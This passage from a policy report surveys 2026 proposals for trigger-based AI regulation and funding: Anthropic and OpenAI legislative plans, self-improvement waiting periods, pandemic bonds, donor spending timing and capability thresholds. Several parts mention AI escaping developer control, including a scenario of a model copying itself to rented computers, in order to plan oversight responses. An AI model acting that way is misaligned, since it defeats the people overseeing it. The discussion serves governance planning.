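The trigger could only have made the duties start earlier. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 December 2026, the duties for listed uses would have begun six months earlier than they now will. But companies help to write the standards, so under the Commission's version they could have delayed their own duties, up to the final date, by working slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive and let companies plan their spending, although companies may have to comply with rules that nobody has yet translated into tests.

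### Transparency first

In the United States, the debate has mainly been about which duties should come first. One popular answer is to require transparency now and add binding safety rules once the risks are clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why Anthropic, the company he leads, held this view and then moved on from it.

In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. It did not know what form these risks would take, or how best to test for and reduce them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore favoured laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. That evidence would help legislators design precise rules later. Anthropic supported laws of this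 kind in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

Amodei's main evidence that this stage is over is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how AI-enabled cyberattacks could endanger banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He thinks biological risks may come soon and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may follow soon after.

The next stage, set out in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, resembles the regulation of aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would need outside testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei allows for a further stage in which the most powerful systems are more like nuclear materials than aircraft and need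 stricter control, but he doesn't want legislators to write those rules yet.

As a conditional plan, "transparency first" was incomplete because its supporters never specified what the disclosures would have to show to trigger binding rules. Amodei declared the transparency stage over in June 2026, but no legislature had promised to act when he did, and anyone who preferred to wait could reply that the risks were still unclear. He worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. It is also hard to tell how much the transparency laws helped, since his main example is a model that Anthropic built itself.

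### Duties that depend on missing tests

OpenAI published its plan for a federal law eight days before Anthropic did. The law would require developers to submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and asked what each duty would need in order to work.

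Khan's main objection is that the plan lists duties without the steps that must come first. Evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits all depend on methods that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies whose models it will measure. The plan also doesn't define "severe risk", although several duties depend on the term. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report.

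The order matters most for the states, because OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws that deal with the same risks. Congress can override a state law in a day, while CAISI may need years to build its tests. Khan warns that in the meantime the state law would be gone and the federal system would not yet work. Legislators could avoid this gap with a sunrise clause, under which federal law would replace state laws only once CAISI has shown that it can evaluate new models on time.

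CAISI would also be unable to block a release if a test went badly. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency would let even dangerous models through by default.

Khan thinks legislators could introduce transparency requirements soonest, because companies already publish reports that could serve as templates. That supports the order Anthropic first favoured. Khan's point about missing tests counts against Anthropic's newer plan, which also relies on tests for loss of control and automated research. A power to block unsafe models is difficult to use and easy to challenge without an agreed test of safety.

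### From "unacceptable risk" to a bill

Anthropic's plan changed when it was drafted as legislation. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

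This trigger is more precise than "unacceptable risk", but it specifies the size of the harm without specifying its probability. A developer could still argue that a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths is neither foreseeable nor imminent, even though it means 10,000 deaths on average.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the framework into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic then promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

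By then Amodei was asking for more than the framework contained. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation at the end of November. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

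The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal (2026) | Who tests models | When the government can block a model | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, June | CAISI | Never | Federal law replaces those on the same risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June | A government agency or authorised private testers | If its risks in four areas are unacceptable | They stay unless Congress passes a rigorous federal law |
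| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | If it poses an imminent risk above a set size | Federal law replaces some |
| Amodei's essay, November | A government agency or licensed private testers | If it poses an unacceptable risk to the public, even before release | States can go further in most areas |

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) is the source for Anthropic's June position on state laws, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the source for Amodei's November position.

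### A waiting period for new models

The most unusual proposal in the November essay is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. The wait would apply automatically, and a qualified agency would have discretion to lengthen it substantially.

It also avoids part of Khan's objection, because officials can count days without knowing how to measure loss of control. They would still have to decide which models are much more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

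Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems during the delay.

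Two forecasts suggest that the legal waiting period would delay AI progress by months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays add up over successive models, but only partly, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) forecasts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

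Both forecasts use models from the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the numbers are. But both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. A short wait could be more useful as time for testing, but only if the tests finish before the wait ends and someone can extend it if the results are bad.

### When demanding evidence prevents it

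Supporters of "transparency first" and opponents of any early regulation can both say they want policy to follow the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if the standard of evidence is set too high, legislators will systematically neglect risks that are hard to document early. It adds that industries have demanded a high standard of evidence before to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s.

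AI companies hold much of the evidence about harm from AI. A legislature that waits for proof of harm before requiring reports may never see the reports that would contain it, and the lack of reported incidents can look like evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so, including registers of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Legislators would then choose transparency as a first stage because it yields information, rather than as a mild substitute for regulation.

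By that test, some transparency laws are much better than others. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to leave out as a trade secret. An annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted version of the report with a regulator.

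In the earlier example of a possibly dangerous model, monitoring that caught half of dangerous models was too weak to change the decision, but monitoring that caught 80 per cent made the conditional plan 5.2 units cheaper than restricting at once. If companies' own reports are like the weaker monitoring and independent tests are like the stronger, the government should be willing to pay up to 5.2 units more for the tests.

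A first stage designed to gather information can still miss dangers that no one has thought of, because companies and testers mostly look for expected ones and a law can only require them to report what they find.

### Rules that companies can plan for

Companies may object that they can't plan around duties that keep changing, a problem that short sunset terms also cause. Skladany answers that companies would know the future rules in advance. This is more convincing for automatic steps than for discretionary ones, because a regulator's future judgement is hard to predict.

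Khan also warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is constantly open to influence, especially from the companies that understand the technology best. American administrative law normally requires an agency that changes binding rules to publish its proposal, take public comments and give reasons. Khan criticises OpenAI's plan for leaving out this process, which lets companies plan and makes it harder for them to capture the regulator. Amodei likewise wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

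These safeguards delay new rules, and AI could change a great deal in the meantime. One compromise is to let an urgent step take effect immediately but expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator completes the normal procedure for making it permanent. American agencies can already skip advance public comment when they have "good cause".

A staged law should also set out how duties relax. Most proposals for AI cover what would make the rules stricter in more detail than evidence that a model is harmless. But under the EU's AI Act, if the Commission has placed a model in the systemic-risk group, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, giving new reasons.

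### Congress at the end of 2026

No federal law yet puts any of these plans into effect. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces to the earlier draft. The bill would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports. Duties would be tiered by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A company would therefore take on more duties as it grew, whether or not its models had become more dangerous.

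*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one professor of public affairs who expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass, and another who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

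On 7 December Amodei said that the next few months would be busy for AI legislation and that he would personally take part at both state and federal level. He also admitted that the leaked draft overrode too many state laws and that Anthropic should not have presented it as close to a complete bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes his statement. Until Congress acts, American legislation on frontier models consists mainly of the state transparency laws that Amodei now considers insufficient.

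## Money set aside to be released on a trigger

The laws in the last section mostly set requirements for AI developers. Other responses to AI need money, whether for workers who lose their jobs or for researchers who test a dangerous model, and raising it during a crisis takes time. With trigger-based funding, a government or foundation commits the money now and writes down what evidence will release it, how much it will pay and to whom.

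Suppose a town is worried about floods. It could arrange the money in several ways:

- It keeps $1 million in a reserve, and the council votes on when to spend it. The money is ready, but no rule releases it.
- It promises a builder a milestone grant for each finished stretch of flood wall. The payment depends on the builder's work rather than on the river.
- It buys ordinary insurance, which pays once the town has shown what the damage cost.
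- It signs a contract that pays $200,000 on the day the river reaches four metres, whether or not the water has damaged anything yet.

Only the contract tied to the river level is trigger-based funding. Insurers sell such contracts as *parametric insurance*. These contracts can pay quickly because nobody has to inspect the damage, but the river level may not reflect how much damage was done. A burst dam on a side stream could ruin the town without triggering a payout if the river stays at three metres.

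### Benefits that rise with unemployment

Governments already use triggers to release very large sums. An *automatic stabiliser* is a tax or spending programme whose rules put more money into the economy when it weakens, without a new vote. Unemployment insurance is the usual example. In a country with a workforce of 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 per cent puts another 8.5 million people out of work. If half of them qualify for $400 a week, spending rises by $1.7 billion a week, and it falls again as people find jobs.

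The United States added another trigger in 1970 with its Extended Benefits programme, which pays unemployment benefits for longer when unemployment in a state is high. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points out that these triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Automatic rules also need somebody able to carry them out. During the pandemic, many states had old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims, and these states took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments.

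### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework sorts possible responses to job losses from AI into three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger".

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes | What would be automatic |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff | Nothing |
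| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules that slow the loss of jobs | Longer benefits, if Congress reforms the present trigger |
| Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years. Possibly new taxes on capital or AI use, a basic income, or public stakes in AI companies | Still longer benefits, as an option to consider |

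The tiers are therefore mostly lists of policy options. Apart from longer unemployment benefits, none of the policies would take effect when unemployment reached 10 per cent unless Congress had passed a law requiring it. The framework doesn't say how long unemployment must stay at that level, or who would declare that a tier had begun. For the highest tier, Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. Alongside the framework, Amodei announced a $350 million commitment from Anthropic to economic research and a fellowship programme, but that money doesn't depend on any trigger.

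Some of the proposals would work poorly if they began only after a trigger, and Anthropic wants to start them now. An investment account that begins with $1,000 and grows by 7 per cent a year holds about $1,970 after ten years but $1,145 after two. A government that opened the accounts after people had lost their jobs would therefore give those people very little.

The unemployment rate also can't show whether lost jobs are coming back. Anthropic wants temporary help for a temporary shock and permanent changes if demand for human work falls for good. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent fall in demand worse by tying people's incomes more closely to their jobs.

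A 10 per cent trigger could also miss a large change. *What will our economic future look like?*, an economic model Anthropic published in September 2026, includes a scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range, but knowledge workers' pay stagnates and workers' share of national income falls from about 60 per cent to 56. In an economy of $36.3 trillion, workers would get about $1.4 trillion a year less than at today's share. Under Anthropic's framework, governments would also watch wages and labour's share of income, but it sets no trigger for either.

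OpenAI has proposed something closer to a conditional plan. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. The extra support would also end when conditions stabilise, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But the list gives no figures for the thresholds, and OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

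Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes a smaller proposal from Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for a programme for workers displaced by automation. It would start at about $700 million a year and be designed to grow or shrink with the number of jobs lost. Divided among the 8.5 million newly unemployed people in the example above, $700 million is about $82 each, so the rule for expanding the programme would matter far more than its first budget.

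Such a rule may be hard to pass in time. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that many of OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only after disruption severe enough to scramble American political coalitions. Congress would then be legislating during the crisis, which a trigger is supposed to avoid. A law passed earlier could, like an if-then commitment, win support from people who doubt the danger.

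### The World Bank's pandemic facility

The World Bank tried trigger-based funding on a global scale with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF). It launched the facility in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how hard it is to raise money quickly during an outbreak.

The facility had a "cash window" of donors' money, which a steering body could spend at its discretion, and an "insurance window" of up to $425 million more. The Bank raised the insurance money by selling bonds to investors and signing similar contracts with insurers. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors lost some or all of their money and the Bank gave it to the world's poorest countries. If not, the investors got their money back. Donors funded the premiums that investors received for taking this risk, which reached 11.5 per cent on the riskier bonds, according to Insurance Journal's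 *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for the Bank's help.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 per cent of all reported cases.
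- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, by the calculation of an independent company.

The insurance did not pay for Ebola in 2018 and 2019 because of its rule about borders. The outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo was severe and had reached Goma, on the Rwandan border, but a World Bank official told the Reuters journalist Strohecker that the bonds covered only events with a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. The cash window, which had no such rule, paid $11.4 million for one Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the next in 2019.

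Covid-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Cases first grew fast enough |
| 13 April | The two weeks of data needed to confirm this ended |
| 17 April | The independent company reported that every condition had been met |
| 27 April | The steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | All of the money had reached them |

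This was the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus. It consisted of all $150 million of the riskier class of cover and a sixth of the $275 million in the other class, and came to about $3 million per country. By the time the conditions were met, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases and the world about 750,000.

The donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, a reasonable price for their insurance. But money for containing an outbreak does the most good at the start. If cases double every week, they grow about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

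Conor Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, doubts that investors asked for the growth rule, which caused much of the delay. He accepts that they needed the conditions for losing their money to be strict and precise enough to stand up in court. But in *The future of pandemic financing*, he points out that no earlier pandemic bond had contained a growth rule, so investors wouldn't have missed it, and its complexity may even have led them to charge more. The rule had other advantages for the designers. Early case counts are unreliable, so waiting made a false alarm less likely, and a less likely payout should also have been cheaper to insure.

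So the delay came partly from a choice between missed dangers and false alarms, as in the earlier formula for setting a trigger. The facility's designers meant the cash window, not the insurance, to pay for the first days of an outbreak, since it could send money within days of approval. The combination is sensible because officials can respond to early signs that no rule anticipated, while a larger sum is held back until the evidence is stronger. But the cash window was small, and neither it nor the insurance could pay for preparations or help a neighbouring country that the disease had not yet reached.

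The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) reported that the Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and told the Financial Times it had no plans for a successor. Devex's opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the Bank should have improved the facility instead, because asking donors for money after a crisis begins also causes delay. Meenan advised that the next attempt start with a simple trigger and add complexity later.

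### Should AI safety donors wait?

Foundations can hold money back without selling bonds or winning a vote. By waiting, a donor earns a return and learns which projects work, which gives the money a quasi-option value. The danger is that the money outlives its purpose. Suppose it grows at a rate r each year, and each year there is a chance q that it becomes too late to help. If a dollar otherwise does the same good whenever the donor spends it, waiting a year pays only when

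(1 + r)(1 − q) > 1

If the money grows by 5 per cent a year, waiting raises its expected value only if q, the yearly chance that it becomes useless, is below about 4.8 per cent. A donor who sees a 10 per cent chance each year that advanced AI will arrive and make further donations useless loses 5.5 per cent of the money's expected value with each year of waiting.

The case for waiting is stronger when other donors are impatient. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models people who fund the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later. This gives an advantage to the impatient donors, who can spend first and leave later funding to the patient ones. A patient donor to AI safety might likewise leave today's grants to others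 and save for a time when fewer people are giving.

Setting money aside works only if the money can still help later. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* mentions a fund that the charity Founders Pledge runs for donors who want to wait, and it concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing risks to humanity's survival changes over time.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more complicated one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. In their model a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and keeps track of three quantities: money, research and influence over AI developers. Money earns a return until the funder spends it. Research includes trained people as well as knowledge. With their best guesses for the inputs, it changes at the rate

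R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

where R is the stock of research and x is yearly spending on it. The exponent means that doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The last term means that old research loses 3 per cent of its value a year as AI changes. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of a good outcome, Q, follows an S-shaped curve, on which extra preparation helps most in the middle. The funder then chooses a spending plan to maximise

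U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and d is a discount rate, set at 2 per cent a year, for other disasters that would make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. At the time, funders were spending no more than about 3 per cent. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely by 2030 and making it safe was hard. In the middle case, with AGI likely by 2040, the best rate was about 12 per cent a year in the 2020s.

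The exponent explains much of this. Suppose a funder receives the same sum every year for ten years. If it spends each sum as it arrives, it ends with about 8.8 years' worth of research, after allowing for research that has gone out of date. If it invests everything at 8.5 per cent and spends it all in the tenth year, it has nearly 15 times the yearly sum to spend, but this produces only about 2.2 years' worth of research.

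The model also includes a trigger, which Cook and Corlouer call a "fire alarm". When it sounds, the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and spends part of the remaining money before then. The plan was 36 per cent better than one with no alarm when the funder could spend 10 per cent over the last six months, and 56 per cent better when the funder could spend 20 per cent over the last year. Surprisingly, the alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it sounded. This may be because early work can bring the funder to the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where last-minute spending does the most good.

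These figures are rough. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reports having thought about some of them for only five minutes. It mostly leaves out research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. In another model of the same decision, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeds 5 per cent a year, even if AGI comes soon. But both models suggest that donors who expect AGI soon should spend faster, though the second comes with many caveats.

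Donors can also lose the money they save. Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, had about $32.3 billion. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after they published.

### Mission hedging

A donor who holds money back has to invest it. Foundations that fight smoking often either refuse to own tobacco shares or choose their investments without considering the cause. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, shows that they might do better by buying more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares rise just as the foundation needs more money to fight it. Roth Tran calls this strategy *mission hedging*.

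In effect, the market supplies the trigger, since the fund grows in the worlds that need it without anyone having to decide. Let V be the good that an extra dollar would do. For each dollar in the fund, the gain from shifting a small share of it from asset k to asset j is

Cov(V, rⱼ − rₖ) + E[V] × E[rⱼ − rₖ]

Each r is an asset's return. The covariance is positive if j does better than k in the worlds where money is most useful. The other term reflects any difference in their average returns.

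Suppose a foundation has $100 million for AI safety and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An extra dollar would do three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow.

| Investment | Value if progress is fast | Value if progress is slow | Expected good (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index fund | $110 million | $110 million | 220 |
| AI shares | $160 million | $60 million | 270 |

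Both investments are worth $110 million on average, but the AI shares do 23 per cent more good.

The result depends on when money is most useful, which is disputed for AI. If fast progress leaves too little time for donations to help, a dollar might do one unit of good in the fast world and three in the slow one. The AI shares would then do only 170 units of good, while the index fund would still do 220. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* argues more generally that investments should return more where a dollar can do more good, rather than where the world is worse. If money does the most good in worlds that are already going well, buying shares that rise in those worlds increases the expected good but also widens the gap between good and bad outcomes. The essay calls this "mission leveraging".

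The shares may also follow AI progress only loosely. If they rise in 70 per cent of the fast worlds and 30 per cent of the slow ones, their expected good falls from 270 to 240. A $10 million cut in their average value would then remove the advantage.

Roth Tran found that foundations don't generally use mission hedging, and told the American Economic Association that it was a strategy for specific foundations. Owning shares in a harmful business might put off donors or help the business, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Mission hedging also ties a donor to one cause, as a discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* notes, so it suits donors who are confident that AI safety will remain their priority.

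AI safety donors may already have more of this exposure than they want. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that possible recipients of the employees' donations remember seeing grants clawed back after FTX collapsed. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist purposes*, a 2026 essay, argues that donors who focus on the far future hold too much of their wealth in Anthropic. If the company does better than its rivals, these donors will all have more to give, and an extra dollar from any of them will do less good. If it does badly, they will all have less to give. Prices can move fast in either direction. *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that shares in makers of chips and other AI hardware lost more than $1 trillion in July.

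Donors who profit from AI may also judge it less clearly. One reader of the essay on Anthropic's shares warned that owning AI stocks gives people a "reason to root for an AI boom" and to play down its risks. Under a conditional plan, this bias could affect whether donors decide that a trigger has been met, if that decision is theirs.

### When money comes too late

Very few AI safety funders, if any, seem to have written release conditions like the World Bank's. Donors mostly hold reserves and decide on grants as they come up. A foundation could set a trigger by promising, for example, to pay $10 million to three named testing groups within a week of any developer announcing that one of its models may have reached the highest risk level the developer has defined.

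Approving grants within a week would not be too fast. The World Bank's facility took 27 days to go from the first sign of rapid growth to allocating the money. OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical level and released the model 27 days later, so a fund as slow as the World Bank's would have approved its grants on the day of the release.

Releasing money quickly doesn't help if there is nobody to hire. If it takes two years to train a safety researcher and the alarm gives one year's warning, a foundation can only hire people who are already trained, often from other safety teams, which raises salaries without adding researchers. Funders may also be short of grant-makers. Cook and Corlouer wrote in 2022 that funders lacked both large projects worth paying for and staff to vet proposals, and that early grants could create more of both. Institutions take even longer to build.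 Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would be most valuable if AGI is far away but would take so long to build that donors can't simply delay funding it.

AI may make some late spending more useful. In Gan's model, stronger AI makes safety research more productive, although later research has less of AI's development left to protect. In the version that compares starting dates for a one-year pause, the best time to start is when AI can automate coding. Starting the pause then cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. A foundation could keep money ready to buy computing power for such research, since that takes much less time than training people. It would still need researchers who know what to ask the AI to do and can check its answers, and it would have to start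 training them before the trigger.

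## Can a trigger be specified in advance?

A foundation can only buy computing power when the alarm sounds if somebody has already decided what counts as an alarm. Laws and company policies depend on the same decision. For a trigger to work, it has to meet four conditions:

- The danger that arrives is one the planners listed.
- The indicator rises and falls with the danger.
- The signal leaves enough lead time for the response.
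- The people who have to act agree on where the danger begins.

The school's oil gauge meets all four, but triggers for AI have run into trouble on every one.

### Dangers without a trigger

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than its earlier models. Anthropic's policy had no trigger for hacking, so the announcement triggered no response under it. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, classified it as High under its own framework, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Yet *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was the weaker of the two on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

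| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the gap between the top two. If both were equally good, Mythos Preview would have had six or more of their eight combined successes about one time in twelve. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported only three successes for it at first. But no model released before 2026 had completed the attack.

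Anthropic had foreseen the danger of hacking but had not settled where to draw the line. An earlier version of its policy named hacking as a danger and described the threshold and the safeguards as "not clear at present". The rewrite of February 2026 dropped the category, six weeks before Mythos Preview appeared. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) had included two hacking abilities in a list of six possible triggers sixteen months before Mythos Preview.

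Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore held its model back more than the company that had a trigger. But nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on this beforehand. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have broken no promise about hacking, and no published standard applied to its safeguards in June.

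One remedy is a longer list, but each new trigger adds false alarms. If every trigger has an independent 5 per cent chance of going off for a harmless model, six triggers will produce at least one false alarm for 26 per cent of harmless models, and twenty will produce at least one for 64 per cent. Karnofsky keeps his list short by asking for a plausible account of how the harm would happen and a real chance of damage above $10 billion even after society has reacted. Fraud might fail this test because banks would improve their defences after the first wave. He also leaves out risks that a cheap safeguard could remove, since developers can adopt the safeguard at once.

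Another remedy is to define the trigger by harm, so that it covers methods nobody has thought of. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for example, applies when a model gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify such a rule by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does. They estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. They compared this with $1 billion, the damage at which a single incident counts as catastrophic under Californian law. To keep the added harm below that amount, safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow.

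Because of this breadth, the answer rests on guesses. The estimate starts from $500 billion a year in harm that cyberattacks already do, but that figure could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the team chose most of the other inputs itself. The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. Public access exceeds the yardstick across the whole range, but whether access for vetted users would exceed it depends on which guesses one accepts.

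Governments can also prepare for dangers that nobody has listed. Mengesha and colleagues start from the response instead of the threat. For example, a government can work out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down. It can do this without knowing how likely the event is. In a small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a range of AI crises. Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the most scenarios. But getting institutions moving was decisive in only 4 per cent of them, while the power to restrict a model already in use was decisive in 32 per cent. General preparation therefore avoids false alarms but is too general to stop many crises. The team rated each capability at most twice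 and treats the ranking as tentative.

### When tests stop giving clear answers

Developers have had triggers for biological weapons from the start, but the indicator is the weak part of these triggers. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this "zone of ambiguity", but the trial's results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

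Anthropic doesn't name the trial, but its description fits the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published six days earlier with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

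| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
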